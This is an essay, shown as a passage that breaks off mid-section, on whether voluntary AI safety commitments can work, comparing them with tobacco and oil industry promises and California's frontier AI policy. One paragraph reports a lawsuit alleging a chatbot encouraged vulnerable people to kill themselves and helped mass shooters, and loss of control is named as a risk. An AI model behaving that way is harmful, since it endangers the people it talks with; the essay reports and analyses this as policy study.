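# Tobacco, Oil and AI: What Past Industries Show About Voluntary Self-Regulation

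## What is a voluntary commitment, and what have AI developers committed to?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known. Since 2023 these companies have publicly made safety commitments to test models before release, guard them against theft, report the test results and, in the extreme case, not build a model at all. No law required any of this when they made most of these commitments.

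Critics compare AI developers to tobacco and oil companies, which knew of serious risks, played them down in public and offered voluntary measures in place of law. Griffin (2023), writing as a policy executive at Mozilla in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, drew the parallel with a more recent case, social media, and called safety promises without penalties or a watchdog "nothing more than a handshake agreement". Defenders answer that AI developers are behaving better because they publish their risks, invite outside testers and ask for regulation. That is true of some of them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five large companies. Anthropic wants an agency with the power to block a dangerous model's release, and Microsoft, in a 2023 document, wanted licences for powerful models. Meta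 rejects any review before release.

### From a promise to a law

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to do something no law requires, with no legal penalty specific to breaking it. In self-regulation, companies write, apply and enforce the rules for their own conduct. In co-regulation, industry writes or applies rules that a public authority can check and enforce. Under binding regulation, the state makes the rule and a breach brings a legal penalty. These arrangements differ in who writes the rule, who checks it and who punishes a breach. The table shows how each would treat the same rule, that a developer must test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

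| Arrangement | Who writes the testing rule | Who checks | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company picks the tests and the pass mark | The company, which may publish a report | Nobody in particular, though customers, staff and the press may react |
| Self-regulation | Companies agree on a common test, often through an industry body | The companies or their industry body | The industry body or business partners, for example by expulsion or by ending a contract |
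| Co-regulation | A public authority sets the aim and industry works out the tests | The company or an auditor first, then the authority if it wants evidence | The public authority |
| Binding regulation | A legislature or agency sets the standard | The agency or inspectors it approves | The agency or a court, by a fine or by blocking the release |

Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, uses "self-regulation" for everything from private arrangements without any legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces. Cetina-Presuel, in *Self-Regulation in the Press, the Media, and Digital Platforms*, also puts co-regulation on this continuum. The narrower sense, private arrangements without legal rules, is more useful for AI because much of the dispute is about whether anyone outside a company can enforce its commitments.

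Actual arrangements also combine these types of regulation. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and to comply with it, but each developer sets its own thresholds and so decides much of what it is bound to do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to co-regulation, because companies that sign it define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable, and the EU's AI Act backs the code. King, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *The spectrum of regulatory models and its application to the digital economy*, found that governments are generally moving towards such blends, with public bodies setting the objectives and private actors working out the means under public oversight. The companies' own proposals vary as well. Google proposes that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded,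 government-supervised body, which is co-regulation. Anthropic's proposed agency would impose ordinary binding regulation.

### Why a promise is hard to judge from outside

Where a promise sits on this scale matters more because outsiders usually can't easily see whether a company has kept it. Information asymmetry, where a company knows much more about its product's risks than regulators or the public do, is large in AI. Suppose a developer promises to test a model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and later reports that the model passed. The developer chose the questions, decided how hard the testers should push, ran the tests on a version that few outsiders had used, and picked which results to publish. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try very hard to draw it out, and outsiders can't tell which from the report.

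The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that when AI companies made their first round of promises in 2023, they were already testing their models before release, and they gave no detail on what the promised tests would involve or who would run them. That makes the testing promise quite hard to break, because a company can keep it by continuing what it already does, in whatever form it chooses. The firm also noted that the companies were already withholding some information, citing competition and safety.

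*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is harsher, arguing that developers design the commitments, define the risks and select the evaluation criteria, and that self-reporting is the only form of accountability. This slightly overstates the problem, since the companies also promised to bring in outside experts, but a company can choose what the experts it invites will see. Closing that gap requires third-party verification, meaning checks by someone the company does not control. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, rates a range of mechanisms under four political scenarios. Self-regulation came out weakest. It was the only scenario that blocked any mechanism outright, and the three it blocked all depend on a trusted outside verifier. Its one comparative advantage was in keeping a model's written reasoning open to monitoring.

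### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to eight commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A second group joined on 12 September, according to the White House (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The full text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies undertook to:

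1. Red-team their models, which means having people attack a model in order to find its dangerous behaviour. Independent experts were to take part, and the subjects included weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias.
2. Work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, against thieves and disloyal insiders.
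4. Offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish a report with each significant new model on its abilities, its limits and the safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

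Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. Anyone can notice a missing report, but it is unclear what would count as failing to prioritise research. The commitments were also narrow in scope. Those about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market. The red-teaming commitment covered major public releases, but not models that a company used only internally.

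The signatories set no penalty for breaking their commitments. Some commitments called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) reported that they lacked details of who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

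### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The promises became more specific ten months later, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Nine of the sixteen first signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada; Mistral AI of France; Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government stressed that the signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

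*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA) centres on a safety framework, which each company that signed agreed to publish before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains how the company will keep each model's risk below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

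Nothing in the 2023 list went so far, but each company still sets the threshold, assesses whether its model has crossed it, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Its home government may give input on the thresholds "as appropriate". Signatories must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its framework, so a company can comply without involving outsiders. Signatories may withhold sensitive commercial details from the public where disclosure would do disproportionate harm, although they should still share them with trusted parties such as governments. They may also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

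As in 2023, the signatories did not agree on any penalty. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the agreement had no legal weight, included no specific risk thresholds and placed no limits on competitors that had not signed.

### What a safety framework contains

Companies had begun writing such frameworks before Seoul, the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve had published one: Magic, NVIDIA and ten of the sixteen first Seoul signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI). This count comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

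Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. The company first describes a threat, such as a novice using a model to make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious, and tests its models against it. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards against theft of its weights and misuse by customers. If the safeguards are not ready, the company stops. OpenAI's framework has two levels for biology. A model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model is "Critical" if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, in which case safeguards must also be in place during development.

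METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contain each element. All twelve include safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Fewer include promises that might demand more of the company. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and an outsider reading the results has to take the company's word that it did so. The frameworks also differ in wording and focus. xAI's outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", and Cohere's deals more with malware and discriminatory outputs than with catastrophe.

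A company that breaks a purely voluntary framework answers to its own management, perhaps to its board, and to public opinion. It can also rewrite the framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4, and five of the nine date from February 2026 or later. The science of testing keeps changing, so frequent revision is not necessarily a fault, but readers have to check which version a company was promising to follow at any given time.

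The most recent joint promise again came from the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page accord with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The outside auditor is a real addition to the 2023 list. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but enforcement is still missing. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for it in what the parties announced.

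### The case for starting with promises

There is still a reasonable argument for starting with voluntary measures, partly because they can take effect quickly. A company can start red-teaming the week it signs a commitment, for example. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine observed in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that binding rules take time to pass, and that the commitments offered some accountability in the meantime.

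The main argument for voluntary commitments is flexibility. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford argues that regulators are poor at anticipating harms that haven't been well studied, and that bad rules do harm. Wildeford's example is American environmental review, which sometimes takes more than four or five years and has stalled clean-energy projects. Under voluntary commitments, companies can try different practices and drop those that fail. Those that work can then become law. In aviation, for example, airlines adopted technical standards through their own associations before federal regulators built on them. California's Senate Bill 53 has since given the argument some support by requiring a document that companies had first created voluntarily.

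Wildeford points out that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. A safety practice that becomes common in the industry can therefore count against a firm that skips it, even if no statute requires it.

The argument holds only if somebody turns the voluntary commitments into law, though. Aviation had decades to turn custom into law, and Wildeford doubts that there will be as much time with AI. In 2023 the White House presented the promises as a step towards legislation. The 2026 accord leaves open that its measures may one day become law, but Trump has opposed federal legislation and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard of self-regulation, which treats voluntary commitments more as the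 goal than as a step towards law.

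## What comparison did California's report draw with tobacco and oil, and what can it show?

California's comparison of AI with tobacco and oil came out of its choice in 2024 between voluntary promises and law. The legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to test whether any model costing over $100 million to train could cause critical harm, and to put safeguards in place. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it held large models to strict standards even in their most basic uses. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in *Senator Wiener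 Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Wiener) that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

Newsom also asked three academics to study the question: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and received over 60 submissions on it, at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), followed on 17 June. It takes no position on any particular bill, but offers legislators principles under the motto "trust but verify". Congress was then considering a spending bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The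 Office of Governor Newsom's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), which announced the report, attacked the moratorium.

Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, likened the governor's creation of a study group to the tactics that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to derail legislation. Harris was one of the reviewers of the report's draft. They mainly objected that the final report has no substantive discussion of liability, and that its publication halfway through the legislative year would stall liability bills until at least 2026.

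The charge of delay is about half right. The veto delayed legislation by a year, but Newsom signed a successor, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025) describes the law as building on the report's recommendations. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, creates a channel for reporting critical incidents and lets the attorney general enforce a civil penalty. The governor's summary doesn't mention liability to injured people or a mandatory outside audit.

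### Why cigarettes appear in a report about AI

Newsom had asked for evidence, but there is little direct evidence yet for the gravest risks of AI. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish harms that clearly already happen, such as scams, fake intimate images and bias, from those for which the evidence is unclear but growing, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. Because a legislature that waited for the second group to appear in injury statistics might wait too long, they also count history, modelling and simulation as evidence. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

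The nuclear example is a bit too easy, because physicists can predict an explosion from a well-tested theory, whereas Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the science of testing AI as immature. The argument therefore has to rely more on the historical cases.

In the first of the three main cases, the internet, nobody hid the risks, and researchers openly published warnings about security. The internet's designers had written the early protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines online, but he lost control of it and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and commercial networks grew on top of them. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that safety has to be built into a technology early, because the opportunity to add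 it doesn't last.

California's report uses the tobacco industry to argue for mandatory transparency. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public statements stressed doubt, and the report infers that the law should make companies disclose what they know about their products' risks. The report uses the oil industry to argue for third-party verification. Energy companies' researchers projected global warming quite accurately while the companies publicly called such projections speculative. The report argues that an independent assessment could have given policymakers a sound basis for acting earlier.

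They add three shorter cases in which regulation worked:

- Regulators assess pesticides for toxicity and reassess them as the science changes. They fine violators, but they also allow emergency exemptions and help farmers adopt safer methods.
- California's building code is extremely prescriptive, down to a maximum height of 7.5 inches for a stair, and builders still put up houses every day.
- Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, over the car industry's opposition. In 1984, 65% of Americans still opposed mandatory seat belt laws. The belts have since saved over 8,900 lives a year without making cars unaffordable.

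California's report says its tobacco and oil cases are not meant to suggest that AI development follows the same trajectory or incentives as those industries, or that AI companies have the same motives. It notes that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, and that only time will show whether real accountability matches these declarations.

### The argument, step by step

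The reasoning is spread over several chapters, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company knows things about the risks of its product that regulators and the public do not.
2. It stands to lose money if those things come out.
3. When both of these were true of tobacco and oil companies, and the companies could choose what to disclose, they misled the public for decades.
4. The law should therefore require companies in that position to disclose what they know, and someone independent should check it.

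The first premise is easy to support for AI. The Foundation Model Transparency Index of 2024, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, scored 14 major developers on what they make public. They averaged 47% for disclosing their models' risks, 31% for disclosing what they do to reduce those risks, and 15% for disclosing what happens once people use the models.

The second premise seems to conflict with the disclaimer, which covers incentives as well as motives. If AI companies don't share the incentives of tobacco companies, it is unclear why the lesson would carry over. Bommasani and colleagues don't resolve this, but a narrower reading does. The two industries can have different incentives overall and still share one, since bad news about a product tends to hurt sales in both. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point elsewhere, observing that every company has to reconcile its other goals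 with a return on investment.

The argument holds even if AI developers' motives differ from those of tobacco and oil companies. Suppose two developers each get a worrying test result a week before a launch. One is run by cynics, who hide it. The other is run by people who care about safety, but they decide to rerun the test later because they have a launch date to meet, a rival is about to release a similar model, and the test might well have been faulty. Both companies then announce that they found no serious risk, and an outsider can't tell them apart. Requiring both companies to disclose the result and let an independent tester repeat the test works without anyone having to judge their characters. It also gives people a reason to believe the sincere developer's reassurances.

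The premise about money has exceptions. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and much of the California report's evidence of growing danger comes from company documents of this kind. Some commenters on the draft concluded that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies were. But a company can gain by publishing some risks, for instance by looking responsible, and still gain by keeping quiet about others.

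The bigger gap is between the third premise and the conclusion, because secrecy was only part of what went wrong. Independent researchers had published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and academic climate projections agreed with the oil companies' internal ones, so legislators could have learned of the risks without company disclosures. The companies cast doubt on these public findings. Mandatory disclosure would have made that harder, since a company can hardly dismiss a projection as speculative after publishing the same projection itself, but it wouldn't have made legislators pass a law. Bommasani and colleagues accept part of this when they call transparency necessary but insufficient. They propose independent verification, which addresses false claims but not political resistance.

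### Where AI differs from tobacco and oil

Researchers could observe tobacco's harms without access to the companies' files. In 1954 a study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The harm from an AI-assisted epidemic can't be measured this way because no such epidemic has happened. AI is closer to oil in this respect, since much of what the oil companies knew also consisted of forecasts. This difference from tobacco strengthens the lesson about disclosure, because a developer's tests of an unreleased model may be the only evidence there is. But it weakens the lesson about stricter measures, because the tests may be wrong and a forecast of harm is a weaker reason to ban something than a count of deaths.

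The product's benefits also matter. Cigarettes caused cancer and offered little benefit, whereas oil powered whole economies and AI may speed up medicine and science. Large benefits weaken the case for bans and slow approvals, because delay can also harm people. They hardly affect the case for requiring test results to be published. But they make the seat belt a weaker precedent than Bommasani and colleagues suggest. Unlike a seat belt, which doesn't limit where a car can go, a safeguard that makes a model refuse dangerous questions about viruses can also hinder someone developing a vaccine.

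Bommasani and colleagues themselves raise the problem of borders. A state can inspect buildings on its territory and largely control cigarette sales, despite some smuggling, but computing technologies, climate impacts and biological threats cross borders. This weakens the lesson for any single government, though less for California than for most, because 32 of the top 50 AI companies are in the state, according to the governor's office. A Californian disclosure law can reach those companies but can do much less about a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, whose models the report cites as evidence that small companies can build influential systems.

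Smokers can at least try to quit and drivers can wear seat belts, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody can meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole once companies have deployed it widely. That strengthens the case for a rule, because many of the people at risk never chose the product. It also changes the purpose of disclosure. A warning on a cigarette packet helps the smoker, but a warning that a model could help someone make a weapon is of no practical use to the person who might be attacked, so it has to go to an authority that can act on it.

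AI is developing much faster than the tobacco case unfolded, which strengthens the case for acting early. The decisive tobacco documents came out through litigation, and the main settlement dates from 1998, more than forty years after the first strong studies. In February 2025, Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against misuse for weapons, and by May it had added them to Claude Opus 4. The working group published its draft between those two dates and had to write new paragraphs on risk for the final version three months later. But detailed rules are harder to justify when the technology changes this quickly. For example, a legal threshold based on the computing power used in training can go out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it, and the working group advises against using such a threshold alone.

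Competition between AI companies strengthens the lesson from tobacco and oil because it makes voluntary disclosure harder. A developer that publishes an alarming test result may lose customers to a competitor that ran the same test and kept quiet, so a duty on all developers to disclose protects the more candid company. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that competitive pressure may discourage companies from taking part in safety frameworks.

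Rivalry between states mostly weakens the comparison with tobacco and oil. A government that sees AI as a contest with another country has its own reasons to keep results secret and avoid slowing its companies down, and some disclosures could help an adversary. The history of nuclear weapons is more useful than tobacco for this problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. One found that countries could share the more complex nuclear safety technologies only where they trusted each other a good deal, because sharing risked exposing sensitive information. Any international system for verifying AI developers' claims would probably face the same obstacle.

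The differences between AI and the two industries weaken the case for bans or licences based on these histories more than they weaken the modest lesson that companies should disclose risks and let others check them. AI is also much more like oil than like tobacco, because AI and oil both involve forecasts, large benefits and effects that cross borders. Tobacco is the more familiar comparison, and the one politicians tend to use.

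### What other officials compare

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, used tobacco to defend one clause of a bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The clause would have stopped large AI companies from releasing models that create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning an event that kills or seriously injures 100 people or does $1 billion or more of damage. In Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act, a state-level AI bill* (2025), Bores explains that the clause was meant to avoid the problem with tobacco companies, which "knew that cigarettes caused cancer but denied it publicly" and kept selling cigarettes.

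Bores is comparing one kind of conduct, releasing a product that the company knows is dangerous. His premises are close to California's, but his conclusion is much stronger, because the clause forbids the release instead of requiring the company to publish the risk. New York has since enacted the RAISE Act, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as adopting the "trust but verify" approach of California's Senate Bill 53.

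Bores has made a second comparison, about lobbying, that is easy to confuse with the first. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he accuses venture capital groups of wanting to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money" and likens this to the tactics of Big Tobacco and Big Oil. Whether this comparison is accurate doesn't depend on how harmful AI is.

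Senator Richard Blumenthal, who helped lead state attorneys general in suing the tobacco companies, goes furthest. The Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Big Tech Knows It's Harming Kids* (2026) compares the business models of technology and tobacco companies, claiming that executives in both industries know their product does devastating harm, but deny it and do nothing because they prefer to profit. The California report expressly declined to make this claim about motives. Blumenthal was promoting the Kids Online Safety Act, and his statement concerns harm to children from technology companies generally, so it does not support the idea that frontier AI developers are hiding what they know about biological weapons or loss of control.

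Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the frontier developer OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including to families, "despite knowing the danger". It alleges that the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped mass shooters and left minors addicted. The comparison with tobacco comes from a journalist, Mak (2026), whose *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* likens the legal strategy to the suits that almost every state brought against tobacco companies in the 1990s. Those suits led to settlements worth billions of dollars and limits on cigarette marketing.

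Uthmeier's allegations are unproven, and OpenAI has previously denied wrongdoing over such harms. If they prove true, they would resemble the tobacco case more closely than anything in the California report does, because the suit concerns injuries to identifiable people and what the company told its customers. A court case can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which is how much of the tobacco evidence became public, but it is poorly suited to addressing harms that nobody has suffered yet.

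### What can cases that went badly teach?

Tobacco and oil are in the California report because they went badly. Bommasani and colleagues explain that they looked for critical junctures at which regulation could have changed the outcome. That is a sensible way to find turning points, but it leaves out the cases in which regulation would have made no difference or done harm. Their cases, other than the internet, which began as a government project, sort like this:

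| | Went badly | Went well |
|---|---|---|
| Companies decided for themselves | Tobacco; oil | None |
| The law set requirements | The weak cigarette warning of 1966, within the tobacco case | Pesticides; building codes; seat belts |

The airlines' early technical standards, Wildeford's example, belong in the empty cell. The cell below tobacco and oil is also incomplete. Its only entry is a rule that was too weak, and it has no example of a rule that was too burdensome, as Wildeford considers American environmental review to be. Some people who commented on the draft noticed this second gap and complained that the cases generally describe policy successes and leave out the failures.

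Bad cases are still worth studying. Air-crash investigators learn a great deal about how planes fail by studying only crashes, but they can't learn from crashes alone how often planes fail, or whether some feature of the crashed plane is just as common in planes that land safely. Similarly, nearly every manufacturer has private knowledge of risk and an interest in keeping it quiet. Tobacco and oil show that this combination can lead to decades of deception, and how the companies went about it. They don't show how common that outcome is across industries.

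The historical record is also skewed. Historians know what tobacco executives wrote because lawsuits made the documents public. A company that successfully hid a risk leaves no scandal to study, and neither does one that quietly fixed a problem and told its regulator. Leaving out the successful concealment makes industry look better than it is, while leaving out the quiet fixes makes it look worse, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

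Hatz defends comparisons of this kind, arguing that two technologies need to be closely alike to copy an institution from one to the other, but not to draw a lesson about what to avoid. On that view, the tobacco case can be a warning against relying on what companies choose to publish, even though cigarettes and language models have almost nothing in common. But Hatz also repeats two warnings from the nuclear literature, that history provides no direct counterfactuals and that a single case is a sample of one. The California report's claim that third-party assessment could have led to better climate policy is plausible, but nobody can test it because it is a counterfactual.

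How much this matters depends on the cost of the rule. Suppose a disclosure rule costs society $1 million and would prevent $500 million of a $1 billion loss if a company were concealing a serious risk. The rule pays for itself if the chance of such concealment is more than one in 500, and two bad precedents are probably enough to make someone take those odds seriously. A licensing system that prevents the same amount but costs $100 million in delayed products would pay for itself only if the chance were more than one in five. To defend that system, a legislator needs to know how often companies in this position conceal serious risks, which can't be estimated from two notorious cases.

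Pesticide rules, building codes and seat belt mandates, the report's successful cases, all include some disclosure or testing, but they worked mainly because the law set safety standards for the product itself. Under a building code, for example, builders have to make stairs that meet the standard, rather than publish a policy on stairs. Bommasani and colleagues don't draw out this implication, but it supports Stein and Harris's complaint that the report's recommendations stop "one step short of guardrails".

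## What did tobacco companies promise, and what came of it?

The California report uses tobacco mainly as a case of secrecy, but American cigarette companies also made a long series of public promises, beginning in January 1954. Some were only statements of good intent. One included an independent administrator, fines, and advance approval of advertisements, so the tobacco record also shows whether a promise with oversight and penalties would have worked.

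### The Frank Statement

The tobacco companies made their first promise after American cigarette consumption fell for the first time in twenty years. By 1953 researchers in several countries had linked smoking to lung cancer, and popular magazines had spread the news. The companies had also frightened their own customers by claiming that their brands were less harmful than their rivals', which reminded smokers that cigarettes might be harmful (Pontius, 1966, *Decision and Aftermath*). Consumption in April 1953 was 1.64% lower than a year earlier, and by July the year-on-year drop had grown to 11.19%.

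On 15 December 1953 the heads of four large companies met in a New York hotel, set up a joint research committee and worked out the text of an advertisement. The advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", appeared on 4 January 1954 in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people. In it, the companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They accepted people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", pledged to support research into every aspect of smoking and health, and promised to cooperate closely with public health authorities.

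Nobody outside the industry had any power to check these promises. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton helped create the research committee, and according to a 1953 document in the firm's files, the industry's one problem was "confidence, and how to establish it".

Some of the executives may have believed what they signed. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed 78 scientific papers in 1953 and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer, but called the animal tests inconclusive. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, recalled that many tobacco officials expected the charges to prove false.

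That defence became much weaker within a few years. In 1956 Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, wrote that the company needed a way to remove certain potentially cancer-causing compounds from cigarette smoke. In 1958 a scientist from British American Tobacco (BAT) visited experts inside and outside the North American industry and reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer. By 1962 Rodgman was calling the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant".

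Philip Morris hardly changed its position in public. George Weissman, a vice president of the company, said in 1954 that it "would stop business tomorrow" if it thought it was selling something harmful. Three years later he told tobacco traders that there was "not one shred of conclusive evidence" linking cigarettes to lung cancer. In 1972 another vice president repeated the offer to stop business. In October 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website that medical scientists overwhelmingly agreed that smoking causes lung cancer, but four months later it told the Securities and Exchange Commission that this was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

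Lawyers suing the industry picked out many of these documents, so the documents are probably the most damaging ones available rather than a fair sample of what company scientists thought. But withholding even one finding would break a promise of openness. In 1955, the head of the research committee said on television that if anyone found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, "it would be made public immediately". In 1962, Rodgman wrote that Reynolds had left much of its data on smoke unpublished because it concerned cancer-causing compounds or material the company might patent.

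Tobacco companies took more than sixty years to correct their earlier claims about smoking. Under a court order, the largest companies began running statements about the harms of smoking in newspapers and on television in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

### The research committee

The companies paid for research, as they had promised. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, awarded grants for four decades. Its scientific advisory board was supposed to be independent, but the companies chose the members, and nobody on the original board was known to think that cigarettes caused disease. Two board members received grants every year they served.

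Clarence Cook Little, the board's first chairman, explained its choices in a court case in 1960. He said the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. Little refused to conduct animal experiments, saying they were relevant only to animals. The committee also didn't sponsor epidemiology, which compares disease rates between groups such as smokers and non-smokers. Those were the main ways of finding out whether cigarettes caused cancer. Little's reason for not studying smoke was circular, because only a study of smoke could have supplied the proof.

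Most of the money went to other subjects. In a 1989 survey of scientists with grants from the council, only one in six said their research had anything to do with understanding how smoking affects health. The vast majority believed that smoking caused a wide range of diseases, but the council never acknowledged that it did. Philip Morris's director of research said in 1970, "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation."

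A company can therefore keep a promise to fund research without producing an answer, if it also chooses the research questions.

The industry extended the arrangement to the doctors' own association, the American Medical Association. The US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesperson on public health, was due to publish a committee's report on smoking in January 1964, and the association had pledged to defer to its findings. *The Boy Who Cried Vape* (2024), from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, recounts how the industry quietly arranged, two months before the report came out, for the association to retreat from that pledge and run its own research programme. Cigarette makers gave $5 million for it, and the sum grew to $18 million over more than a decade. Three members of the Surgeon General's committee agreed to help oversee the programme.

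### How manufactured doubt worked

A company that says a danger is unproven is much harder to refute than one that flatly denies it. In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote that the industry had spent nearly twenty years "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". It had also, he wrote, defended people's right to smoke and called for objective research as the only way to settle the question. The best-known statement of the idea, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 memo at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, quoted by the British campaign group ASH. The memo's reasoning was that nothing else competed so well with what the public took to be established fact.

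In practice, the companies began by asking for proof that nobody could provide. The Surgeon General's committee reviewed about 7,000 studies, but the industry dismissed its findings as "statistical" and lacking clinical proof, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society. Evidence about cancer in people was bound to be largely statistical, because researchers could not randomly assign people to smoke for decades.

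The companies then pointed to research under way. As long as they were paying scientists to study the health effects of smoking, they could call the question unresolved, and the Frank Statement's promise of research became a reason to wait. Reynolds was still making this argument in 1985, in advertisements that mentioned both its research funding and the "open" controversy over smoking.

Rival explanations helped keep the question open, and Panzer recommended two. One was that smokers differ from other people in some way that also makes them ill, and the other was that too many things contribute to these diseases to single out cigarettes. Scientists comparing people who chose different habits do have to consider the first possibility, and diseases often have several causes. But by 1972 the industry was choosing these explanations based on how believable the public would find them.

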